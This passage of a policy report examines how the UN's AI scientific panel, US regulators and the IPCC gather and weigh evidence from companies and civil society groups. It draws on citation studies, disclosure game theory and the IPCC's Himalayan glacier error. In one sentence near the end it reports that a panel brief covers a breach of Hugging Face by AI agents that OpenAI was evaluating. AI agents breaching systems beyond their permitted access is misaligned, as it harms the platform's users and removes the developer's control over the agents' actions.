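Governments' complaints about the appointments concerned other governments more than companies. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected to the "nontransparent" selection and said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Its objection about transparency was reasonable, because the UN's published criteria (expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders) are too broad to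 explain why 40 people were chosen and more than 2,500 were not.

### The dispute over industry's place

In early 2025 the UN surveyed outside organisations on how the panel should work. Five members of the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups, sent a joint response. They wanted the panel to exclude "industry-backed stakeholders" but to be free to consult the private sector independently. They also asked for strict rules on conflicts of interest and for funding that gave donors no say over the agenda.

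Their argument in IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's Submission to the UN Survey* starts from the premise that AI is closely tied to existing economic and political power. If so, a panel that includes companies would include some of the interests whose effects it has to assess. The five groups also feared that governments might use the panel to delay or weaken regulation. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* says the consultation they had in mind would take place under clearly defined terms. Companies would then answer the panel's questions without helping to write its conclusions.

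One of the five, Global Partners Digital, also sent a joint response with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Their *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* would have barred members funded directly by industry. But it would have let the private sector nominate independent experts, and it suggested that companies support them through a trust fund. A trust fund breaks the direct link between a donor and an expert, though the experts would still know which sector had nominated them. The two groups also wanted the UN to publish members' declarations of interests and hold open consultations where outsiders could submit information. Of the civil society proposals, these consultations came closest to a call for evidence.

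Researchers at Oxford wanted companies closer to the work. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, agreed that the main expert committee should have no direct ties to industry or government. Their rule excluded current employees and well-paid consultants, but not former employees. They then added two ways in:

- One advisory council for industry and another for civil society would each meet the committee at least three times a year. They would comment on the draft, and each could add a footnote to the report if all its members agreed.
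- Four working groups would each have 15 to 20 experts, of whom up to three could have ties to industry or civil society.

Morse and colleagues argued that people in industry have unmatched information about what AI can do and how it might go wrong, and may share it more readily at regular meetings. They valued civil society for monitoring how AI affects marginalised people. With at most 12 such experts on a panel of 60 to 80, neither sector could outvote the rest. The footnotes are a weaker idea because companies could use them to put a lobbying position inside a scientific report, though rival developers would rarely agree unanimously on one.

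| Proposal | People from industry | How outside evidence would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Five members of the Global Digital Justice Forum | Excluded if industry backs them | Independent consultation of companies |
| ECNL and Global Partners Digital | No direct industry funding, but companies can nominate independent experts | Open consultations |
| Morse and colleagues | None on the main committee, up to three in each working group | Two advisory councils |
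| Resolution 79/325 | Allowed if they disclose their interests, with no more than two from one employer | Informal consultation of experts |

The General Assembly adopted none of the three designs. It did not exclude people from industry, create advisory councils or set up an open consultation. Successive drafts had reduced the role of outside experts. In February 2025 a United Nations (2025) paper proposed letting the panel invite specialists "to participate in specific areas". The March draft still let a committee invite outsiders to engage with the working groups. By July a United Nations (2025) draft allowed only informal consultation, and the adopted resolution kept that wording.

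States also dropped another safeguard. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reports that the May draft had an independent committee of 20 choose the panel's members. Half of the committee would be nominated by governments and elected, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. The final text left the shortlist to the Secretary-General alone. A committee would have made the American complaint harder to sustain, though it might not have chosen better people.

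Employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft can help write the panel's conclusions, which the Forum's members wanted to prevent. Yet the panel gets little of the benefit that the Oxford researchers hoped for, because employees serving in a personal capacity are presumably not free to share their employers' unpublished test results. They can still explain how developers run their tests and warn colleagues when a published claim looks weak. A formal request to the companies would have been more likely to produce data.

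### The Global Dialogue's call for inputs

In 2026 the UN issued a public call for written inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, not to the panel. Resolution 79/325 created both the panel and the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss international cooperation. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, reported that the Dialogue's portal would take submissions until 30 April and that these would help inform the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The proposed themes were AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights.

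The Dialogue is a political forum, so submissions to it may consist of opinions. A trade association can ask for compatible national rules, and a charity can ask for a ban on facial recognition in public places. Nobody needs to check whether either has sent all the relevant studies, because the Dialogue's job is to discuss what countries should do, whereas the panel's is to establish what is true.

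Evidence sent to the Dialogue could still reach the panel indirectly. The panel plans to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account, and the Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary of each session. But suppose a hospital association sends the Dialogue records of 300 mistakes by a medical chatbot. The co-chairs might write only that participants raised concerns about health. The panel would learn that people were worried, but not how often the chatbot made mistakes or which ones it made.

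### What the preliminary report relied on

In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the panel at its first meeting to settle its methods, form working groups and deliver a substantive assessment within a few months. The members did so in under four months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

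The United Nations panel's preliminary report credits no outside reviewers. It lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and a secretariat of UN staff, three of whom helped with drafting and editing and answered to the panel on matters of substance. The panel describes the document as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so most of that consultation was apparently still to come. Companies and civil society groups therefore contributed mainly through their published work.

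That work makes up a fair part of the 386 references, alongside journal articles, preprints, news stories and UN documents. Nineteen entries name an AI developer as author or publisher, and ten of these only document models in a passage on open-source AI. The actual number of company papers is higher, because most entries for preprints and articles omit the authors' employers. Unlike the *International AI Safety Report*, which marks company sources with an asterisk, the panel does not identify them.

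A reader therefore has to look up each reference to see where a claim comes from, and in some places it matters:

- The panel writes that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". Its only source is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. A statement from one company has become a finding about the industry.
- A passage on health describes an AI assistant that reached 93% accuracy in sorting patients, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". It names neither product. The reference leads to a trade magazine's article about an assistant from Sber, a Russian banking and technology group.
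- A long box on cyberattacks relies mostly on Anthropic's account of its Mythos model and an article by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had used the model.

The cyberattack evidence is better than its origins might suggest, because other people can examine a software flaw and Mozilla could count its own repairs. Those rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The box also reports that the newest models scored 83.1% on a test of reproducing known flaws. That figure has no reference of its own, and few outsiders could have repeated the test because developers had restricted access to the models.

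Civil society organisations provide evidence that academics could not easily gather. The panel cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, for its assessment of more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. It cites the American Civil Liberties Union for at least 14 known cases in which American police wrongly arrested someone after relying on facial recognition. Both figures are minimums, since each organisation can count only the cases it finds.

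All three of the panel's charts on AI progress and spending come from Epoch AI, and one also includes METR's measurements. Epoch is a sensible source, but its choices about which tests to include shape most of what a minister will see about the speed of progress. The panel does not mention that OpenAI commissioned problems for FrontierMath, which one of the charts includes.

The panel also drew on fewer than 386 separate works. At least 35 entries repeat a work already on the list, including the 2026 safety report, which appears under two numbers. The panel relies on that report for some of its main points, such as the warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Bengio led both the panel and the safety report, but a government that reads both documents may think that two bodies independently reached the same view.

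Panel members wrote or co-wrote at least 17 of the entries. This is hard to avoid when the members are prominent researchers, and nothing suggests they chose their own work unfairly. But a member is poorly placed to judge how much weight their own paper deserves, which is a good reason to have outside reviewers.

Reviewers might also have caught some slips. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The economics chapter says, more carefully, that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The panel also describes the rise in Firefox repairs as a "1,000% surge", but its own figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%.

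### How sure the panel was

The UN's climate panel rates its confidence in its main findings, but the AI panel did not, so readers have to judge its confidence from the wording. According to a disclaimer at the front, the text represents a "broad consensus" and no member is expected to endorse every point. The disclaimer covers the whole document, so readers cannot tell whether all 40 members accept a particular finding or a minority doubts it.

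Weak claims can then look as well supported as strong ones. In its section on chatbots and mental health, the panel writes that studies document harmful responses in 9% of interactions. It gives no reference for the figure and does not identify the chatbots or what counted as harmful. A minister could reasonably conclude that nearly one in ten chatbot conversations does harm, but the figure would not show this if it came from, for example, a test built around people in crisis.

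On jobs, the panel cites one study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, and another that found almost no effect in Danish data. It calls the contrast evidence that the same technology can have different results in different institutional settings. That may be right, but the American figure covers workers aged 22 to 25, and the panel gives no age limit for the Danish one. The gap could come from differences in the workers studied or the methods used, rather than differences between the two countries.

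Near the end, the panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include effects on jobs, the help that AI might give to people making biological weapons, and whether rules for AI work in practice. The list corrects the impression left by the earlier passage on jobs. These caveats would be more useful next to the findings they qualify, since few ministers will read 45 pages to learn how far to trust a claim on page 18.

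The panel handles economic forecasts best. It presents estimates ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply, and it explains which assumptions account for the differences. Governments can therefore see how much experts disagree and why.

### Reception

Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had smoothed over disagreement in its report, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They argued that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to differ, and that an independent panel is valuable because it makes those differences visible. By contrast, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the panel for reaching a high degree of consensus in a very short time.

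Without a record of the discussions, outsiders cannot tell whether the members agreed or ran out of time to argue. Bengio could have followed the example of the 2024 interim safety report, which printed Ireland's objections at the back. A few signed notes of dissent would have answered much of the criticism with little effort.

Bradley McNeil made a different objection in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026). He pointed out that the panel warns of power gathering in a few companies while promoting a worldwide spread of AI that needs those companies' money and expertise. He also thought the panel's claims of independence needed more support. The first criticism is partly about policy, because a country can accept foreign investment and still limit its dependence. But it also bears on the evidence, because deciding what counts as an "opportunity"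 involves a political judgement even when every study cited is sound.

The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. None of them is an AI developer, but the resolution allows companies to contribute as long as the UN makes the contributions public.

UN officials were more enthusiastic than the evidence justified. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, said in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) that the realities it described were now "independently verified". The panel's members had read and summarised other people's research, as their mandate requires, but had not repeated the tests or audited the companies' figures.

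Three weeks before the release, Tony Oweke wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like the panel need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that they lose authority when they fail to balance the two. Oweke once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The panel's membership serves its legitimacy well, with 19 women and 21 men from every UN region. Its credibility will depend more on procedures it has yet to publish, such as how it chooses sources and handles members' conflicts of interest.

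### Plans for 2027

The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. Before then it can issue thematic briefs, and it has named AI and the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the possible subjects. It released the first brief on 21 September 2026, as announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The brief covers a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating.

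The panel promises "structured consultations" and close engagement with scientists for the full report. It does not seem to have issued a public call for evidence. The United Nations' only guidance for organisations that want to take part is that the panel may consult experts informally and that further information will appear on its website.

The resolution does not prevent the panel from doing more. The panel could publish a list of questions, invite anyone with data to answer them, and ask each contributor to declare its interests and describe any relevant results it left out. The panel's forty unpaid experts could not read thousands of replies by themselves, so the secretariat would need staff to sort them.

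The panel may have few chances to improve its methods. In 2027 the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel, and may then decide whether the panel should continue in its present form.

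## What organisations submit: 2,664 comments on US AI policy

Nobody has published organisations' replies to Bengio's 2024 call for evidence. US public consultations are much better documented, because federal agencies post most of the comments they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,664 of those comments to measure how much evidence companies, charities and others cite when they write to the government about AI.

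Before making a rule, a US agency generally has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it and consider the comments. Agencies also issue requests for information, often before they have drafted anything.

### How the researchers counted

Tran and colleagues searched the US government's official journal for AI terms and got 208 results. They kept 40 consultations, run by 10 agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These consultations had drawn 13,698 comments.

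The researchers then discarded four fifths of the comments. Most of these (10,452) were shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments, and nearly all the rest were form letters. The researchers also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns, files with little readable text, such as images and spreadsheets, and every attachment after the first. One of their statistical tables covers only 26 consultations, so the other 14 may have had no comments left.

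Dropping short comments makes sense in a study of citations, but it removes most of what members of the public wrote. The paper reproduces two campaign letters, one from an animation artist and one from a small business owner. Both complain in almost the same words that AI threatens their living. Both writers may still have lost work, and an assessment body studying jobs might want to ask them about it.

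Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model extracted the citations. In a test on comments the researchers had marked up by hand, it found 80% to 90% of the citations, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct. The final count was 26,540 citations, of which 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources.

Long comments have room for more citations, so a raw count would partly measure length. The researchers therefore used a regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the number of citations differs between kinds of commenter among comments of the same length. The regression also accounted for the habits of organisations that commented repeatedly and for differences in how many citations each consultation attracts. The researchers compared each group with businesses, the largest group, which sent 709 of the comments.

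### Who cites what

For a comment of typical length, the regression predicts about four citations from a business, nine from a civil society organisation and ten from a university. The table gives each group's citations as a multiple of the business figure. Brackets mark groups whose difference from business could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All citations | Websites | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
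|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 2.55 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| University | 2.40 | (1.52) | 8.16 | (1.59) | (1.19) |
| Government body | 2.15 | (1.63) | 5.57 | 3.41 | (2.84) |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.73 | (1.13) | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Given the margins of error, the civil society figure of 2.32 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.83 to 2.95, and the university figure of 2.40 anywhere from 1.74 to 3.32. There is therefore no good evidence that universities cite more than civil society groups overall. The two clearly differ in what they cite, since universities' lead over businesses comes almost entirely from research articles, while civil society groups cite more of every type of source than businesses do.

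Trade associations often represent companies that also submit their own comments, and they cite far more law and government material than those companies do. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations. The business row alone understates how well industry as a whole documents its case.

Tran and colleagues interpret the results using terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "honest broker" widens the range of options open to a decision-maker, and an "issue advocate" narrows it. The researchers call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source, and see businesses as issue advocates. The data are not enough to support these labels, because a campaign group could cite forty documents of four different kinds, all in support of one ban. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record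 which options a comment endorsed, and that their measures are only indicators.

### Preprints and self-citation

Preprints accounted for 41.9% of the citations to research, or 1,867 of 4,451. The count uses each paper's status on the day the comment was submitted, so a preprint that passed peer review a month later still counts as a preprint. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society, but these differences largely disappeared after adjustment for comment length and the habits of particular organisations. Of the 921 separate preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More will probably follow, since many were recent.

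An assessment body that refused preprints would therefore lose about two fifths of the research these commenters cited, from charities and universities as well as companies.

The researchers found no reliable difference between groups in how likely a comment was to contain a self-citation, though they had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups do. Thirty-eight commenters, or 5% of the 779 in this part of the analysis, produced 54.8% of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations.

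A separate table covers only research papers.

| Commenter | Research works cited | Own research | Own research as a share | Preprints among own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 748 | 117 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Civil society | 1,302 | 179 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| University | 1,146 | 462 | 40.3% | 38.5% |

When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints. That figure rests on only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a question for further study. They also write that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but their table shows businesses citing university research far more often. Part of that gap may come from the method, because databases record authorship more completely for academic papers than for web pages.

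Citing oneself can be reasonable, since a laboratory that ran the only test of a model has nobody else to cite. But an assessment body that gets several submissions from the same few organisations should check whether they all ultimately rely on the same few studies.

### What a citation count misses

A citation shows that the commenter believes a source exists, but the source may be unsound or may not support the sentence that cites it, and the sentence may be false.

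Tobacco researchers have read the sources that companies cite, which is slower than counting them. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014) examined 74 pieces of evidence that four tobacco companies had cited against plain cigarette packaging in Britain. It judged the quality poor and found no independent, peer-reviewed evidence that supported the companies' case. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) looked at how two of the companies presented the science. A simple count measures neither the quality of evidence nor the accuracy of its presentation, because poor and misquoted studies still add to the total.

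Peer review doesn't guarantee that evidence is independent of industry either. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* compared 57 submissions on e-cigarette rules in New Zealand. Peer-reviewed work made up 37% of the evidence cited by industry and 64% of that cited by health organisations. But 11 of the 18 industry-cited sources with links to tobacco companies had passed peer review.

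Closer reading is possible at the international level too. In *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021) listed every relevant factual claim in the food industry's submissions to World Health Organization consultations, noted whether the company gave any evidence for it, and assessed the quality and independence of that evidence. Starting from the claims is better than starting from the citations because it also picks up claims that have no source. No comparable study of AI submissions seems to exist.

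The website category poses a further problem for AI. Tran and colleagues counted a document as research if it came from a scholarly site or appeared in an academic database. A system card on a developer's own site would probably count as a website, alongside blog posts and news stories, yet system cards are among the main sources for the *International AI Safety Report*. So some of the "informal" evidence in business comments may be what an assessment body needs.

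The study also contains little information about unpublished data. A company that explains how its own product failed has no reason to cite anybody, so a comment with no citations could be the most useful. The researchers removed any test results that a company attached as a second file or a spreadsheet, because they were studying what commenters cite. That was fair for their purpose, but it excluded the kind of material that Bengio asked companies and charities to send.

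The counts also can't show which organisations influenced policy. Many of the consultations have not led to any regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to measure. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when agencies mentioned a public comment, they changed nothing in the binding text about two thirds of the time. Agencies often mention comments to protect themselves in court. Tran and colleagues also cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which are different from a list of references.

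### Information capture

Tran and colleagues set out partly to test the idea of information capture, a term from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how a party can gain control of a regulation by swamping the process with more information than anyone needs. US agencies must consider everything they receive, and the law does almost nothing to make people edit what they send. Agency staff struggle to keep up, and charities drop out when they run out of money for experts who can read the file. The party that can afford to continue then faces little opposition. Wagner argues that this can happen even if nobody intends it.

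Tran and colleagues found little support for the view that public comments alone are a means of information capture, because businesses cited less than other organisations. But their main comparison holds length constant, and length is a large part of Wagner's complaint. If a company sends 200 pages with 40 citations and a charity sends 10 pages with 10, the charity has five times as many citations per page, but the company's document takes twenty times as long to read. Wagner also counts meetings, telephone calls, petitions and appeals, which the study does not cover. The finding still weakens the narrower claim that companies put more references in their comments than other groups do.

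An international panel does not have the American duty to consider every word of a submission, so it could limit each one to ten pages or ask for a two-page summary with the data attached.

### From American rules to an international report

People write to a US agency to change a rule. They may point to a court decision to warn the agency that it could lose a lawsuit, which helps explain why trade associations cite so much law. Legal material is of little use in a report on what AI can do, and the same associations might send something quite different if they were asked a scientific question.

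The contributors would also differ. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied with local worries about AI and with how each government designed and publicised its consultation. In Australia, individuals made up 36% of respondents and firms about 24%. An American consultation presumably attracts mostly American organisations, so it can't show what Chinese developers or African charities would send to the United Nations.

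Companies also have good reason to leave confidential information out of their comments, because US agencies normally post them online. A body that could promise to protect trade secrets might get more data, but readers could not check it.

Some of the findings probably carry over. The heavy use of preprints reflects how AI researchers publish, which is much the same everywhere. Organisations that tend to cite themselves will likely do so in Geneva too. The ratio of 2.32 between charities and businesses is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on who takes part and what the agency asks.

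### Milgrom and Roberts on interested parties

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when a decision-maker can rely on contributors who have a stake in the outcome. They found that the full facts can come out through either scepticism or rivalry.

The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) illustrates the sceptical route with a food seller who may be vague but must not lie. The buyer reads every claim in the way least favourable to the seller, and so takes "not more than 30% fat" to mean exactly 30% fat.

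The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of dangerous requests, and only the developer knows which. A sceptical reader treats "no more than 30%" as 30%. If the true figure is 5%, the developer publishes it, because a vague claim would make the chatbot look worse than it is. Developers at 10% and 20% publish for the same reason. Only a developer at 30% gains nothing by being precise, because the reader already assumes 30%.

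Rivalry between organisations can help a less careful reader. Suppose the true rate is 20%, and both the developer and a hostile charity have the test results. If the developer says only that the rate is between 5% and 30%, and a trusting reader believes 5%, the charity will show the reader the results. If the charity had hinted at 30% instead, the developer would have shown them. Any mistake by the reader hurts one side, and that side can use the results to correct it.

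The argument is sound, but it depends on several premises:

- Contributors can withhold evidence, but they can't get away with false claims.
- A sceptical reader knows what each contributor wants and what evidence it could produce.
- Rivals have opposed interests and hold the same evidence.
- Producing the evidence costs little.

### How well the premises fit AI

Outsiders often can't check a developer's figures, so the ban on lying is weaker than the argument needs. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) points out that when people can misreport facts without losing too much, a decision-maker may get conflicting advice and choose badly. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares a single biased source with two sources biased in opposite directions. In its model, the second source helps if it has enough to lose by misreporting. Otherwise it may add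 distortions, and a very sceptical reader can sometimes do better with one source. California's penalties for false statements about catastrophic risks give developers more to lose by lying. A campaign group that exaggerates mostly risks its reputation, so an assessment body has to check critics' claims too.

Readers know roughly what developers want. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. But a developer can gain both from boasting about its model's power and from playing down the danger, so a sceptical reader may not know which to suspect.

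The case for expecting full disclosure assumes that readers know what evidence exists, and in AI this is its weakest assumption. Readers can assume the worst about six unpublished tests if they know that a developer ran ten and published four, but not if they have heard of only those four. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews a line of research showing that full disclosure breaks down when readers don't know how much evidence someone has and that person can't prove that they have no more.

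In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, half have dangerous models. Half of the developers with dangerous models, and half of those with safe ones, have tested for the danger. The 25 with good results publish them, while the 25 with bad results and the 50 that never tested stay silent. Of the 75 silent developers, 50 have dangerous models, so a reader should put the chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous at two thirds. If the reader knew that every developer had tested, they could conclude that every silent developer had a dangerous model. Because some haven't tested, the reader can't tell which silent developers got bad results.

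Developers could close this gap by promising to publish every evaluation, but not all of them do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a framework in which a developer said it aimed to share information about serious risks with governments. The paper found no commitment to publish evaluation reports when the developer deploys a model.

The US comments show that AI has many rivals with opposed interests, but few of them hold the same evidence. A charity can correct a company that misdescribes a published study, but it can't produce an internal test it has never seen. Other developers might know what to look for, but their interests are only partly opposed, because they compete for customers while often wanting the same light regulation.

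Giving critics more access would help if they could also publish what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses outside reviewers who work inside a developer, and notes that what the public learns can range from nothing to a detailed report. Complete secrecy may make developers more willing to let reviewers in, but it removes public pressure to fix the problems reviewers find. One option is to give the developer limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the reviewers keep control of the text. The paper also cites proposals for safe harbours, which would protect good-faith testers from legal threats and losing their accounts.

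*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) drops the assumption that everyone holds the same information. It finds that when disclosure is burdensome, each contributor discloses less if it expects others to disclose more, because their evidence will already bring the reader part of the way to the truth. Adding a contributor, even an opposed one, can therefore leave the decision-maker worse off. For an AI developer, the burdens include staff time and the exposure of trade secrets or details that might help an attacker.

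The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs more than disclosing it. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Under such penalties, each extra contributor makes the others disclose more. An assessment body cannot fine developers, but it could publicly name those that refused to say what they had left out.

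Lipman and Seppi's *Partial Provability in Communication Games* shows that interested parties can reveal information credibly even when they can prove very little. For example, a developer that can't release its test questions could let an auditor confirm how many tests it ran.

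## Unpublished reports and open review in climate and biodiversity assessments

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, accepts reports by companies and campaign groups as evidence and lets almost any expert comment on its drafts. In 2007 it published a false claim that the glaciers of the Himalayas could vanish by 2035, citing a report by the conservation group WWF. Outsiders could later work out how the mistake went uncorrected because the IPCC posts reviewers' comments and the authors' replies online. The AI safety report does not do this.

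### Which sources the IPCC accepts

Much of the information governments want about climate change is never published in a journal. A farmers' co-operative that tries a new crop, or a power company that cuts its emissions, will usually write up the results elsewhere, if at all. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by an organisation of national science academies, cites an analysis of the 14,000 references in the panel's 2001 report. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science, but only 59% in the volume on impacts and adaptation and 36% in the volume on cutting emissions.

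In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) tells authors to prioritise peer-reviewed work but recognises that reports from governments, industry and other organisations can "provide crucial information". It rules out blogs, social media, broadcasts and scientific results shared privately. Newspapers and magazines are "in general" not valid sources. Authors must review the quality and validity of every source before using it.

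If the public can't obtain a document, the authors must send a copy to the IPCC's staff. Reviewers can then ask to see it, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case someone later alleges an error. A company can therefore submit an unpublished study, but it can't require that only the authors read it. Almost any expert can register as a reviewer, so a competitor or critic might ask for a copy.

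The IPCC's standing rules also encourage experts to send evidence directly to the lead authors before the first draft, without waiting to be asked. Experts should support their material with references and attach any unpublished document they cite. Bengio's 2024 call for evidence on AI had no published equivalent to these modest requirements.

### How open review works

Experts can apply to review IPCC drafts without being nominated. They declare their own expertise on the IPCC's registration form and can list up to five publications. The IPCC generally accepts applicants unless they fail to show relevant qualifications, and the work is unpaid, according to a guide by the InterAcademy Partnership (2025). The latest round ran from 10 August to 2 October 2026 and covered the first draft of the next volume on physical science (World Climate Research Programme, 2026). Experts comment on the first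 draft, and then experts and governments comment on the second.

The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science received 78,007 comments. The 2007 volume on impacts, which contained the glacier claim, received over 40,000 from 1,181 experts and 41 governments, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report (AR4)* page. Even with open registration, some chapters received more comments than others. According to the InterAcademy Council, the chapter on Australia and New Zealand received 2,108 and the chapter on small islands received 1,023.

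Each chapter has two to four Review Editors, who may not write or review that chapter. They have to make sure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment, and they report on this in writing. The authors don't have to accept a comment. The IPCC warns reviewers that their comments will not be anonymous, and it publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is out. Anyone can then see what a company's employee asked for and how the authors responded.

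The drawback is the amount of work. Some people the InterAcademy Council consulted also feared that campaigners with strong views on climate change would organise to swamp the authors with comments. They suggested requiring reviewers to support their comments with evidence or citations.

### Where the year 2035 came from

The faulty paragraph in the IPCC (2007) report contained two contradictory predictions. The likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high", but their area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Readers didn't need expertise in glaciers to notice the contradiction. The preceding paragraph also gave the glaciers' present area as three million hectares, which is only 30,000 square kilometres, not 500,000.

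In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) traced the references to their sources. WWF had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* news story about an unpublished study, and that study gave no date for the Himalayan glaciers' disappearance. The area figures seemed to come from a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, which covered glaciers worldwide and gave the date as 2350. Somebody had apparently rearranged the digits of 2350 to get 2035. To vanish by 2035, the Himalayan glaciers would have had to melt 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999.

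WWF may not have been the real source of the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers. *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) found that the IPCC's wording closely matched an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*, including the 500,000 figure, which WWF never gave. The magazine and the IPCC also made the same arithmetic error. Both said the Pindari glacier had retreated 135 metres a year, as if its retreat of 2,840 metres had taken 21 years. It took 121 years, from 1845 to 1966, so the correct rate is about 23 metres a year, which WWF gave.

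Banerjee and Collins speculate that one author pasted the magazine's text into working notes and another added the WWF citation when a reviewer asked for more references. If so, the authors cited a document they had not used.

WWF still made a serious mistake. Its *Overview of Glaciers* presents the 2035 prediction as a quotation from the unpublished 1999 study, which does not contain that sentence. WWF's Nepal office later admitted "certain lapses and errors", myRepublica reported.

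### What the reviewers noticed

Six experts reviewed the glacier section in the first draft and none criticised it, according to the InterAcademy Council. Reviewers read the second draft more carefully.

| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben Gurion University | How can 100,000 square kilometres remain if the glaciers disappear? | They had "missed to clarify this one" | Nothing |
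| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some glaciers in the western Himalayas may be growing, as these papers suggest | They could not get hold of the papers | Nothing |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC staff | The section has only one reference | They had added more | Two new references, including WWF |
| Government of Japan | Two comments questioned how probable the melting was | They had made "appropriate revisions" | The word "likely" in one sentence |
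| Government of India, on the summary | The conclusion is drastic and needs a reference, or should go | They had removed the boxes and shortened the text | The summary for policymakers omitted the claim |

Fowler's papers can't have been very hard to find, since other IPCC authors had cited at least one of them. Banerjee and Collins also found eight comments on the section where the authors replied that they had made revisions, but in five of those cases the final text had not changed.

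The IPCC (2006) record of comments on the rest of the chapter suggests that the authors were rushing. In a run of 96 comments shortly before the glacier section, they answered 44 with "Appropriate editing made". When one reviewer asked them to delete a paragraph on managing coasts, they replied that they could find only one reference, which was apparently meant as a reply to somebody else.

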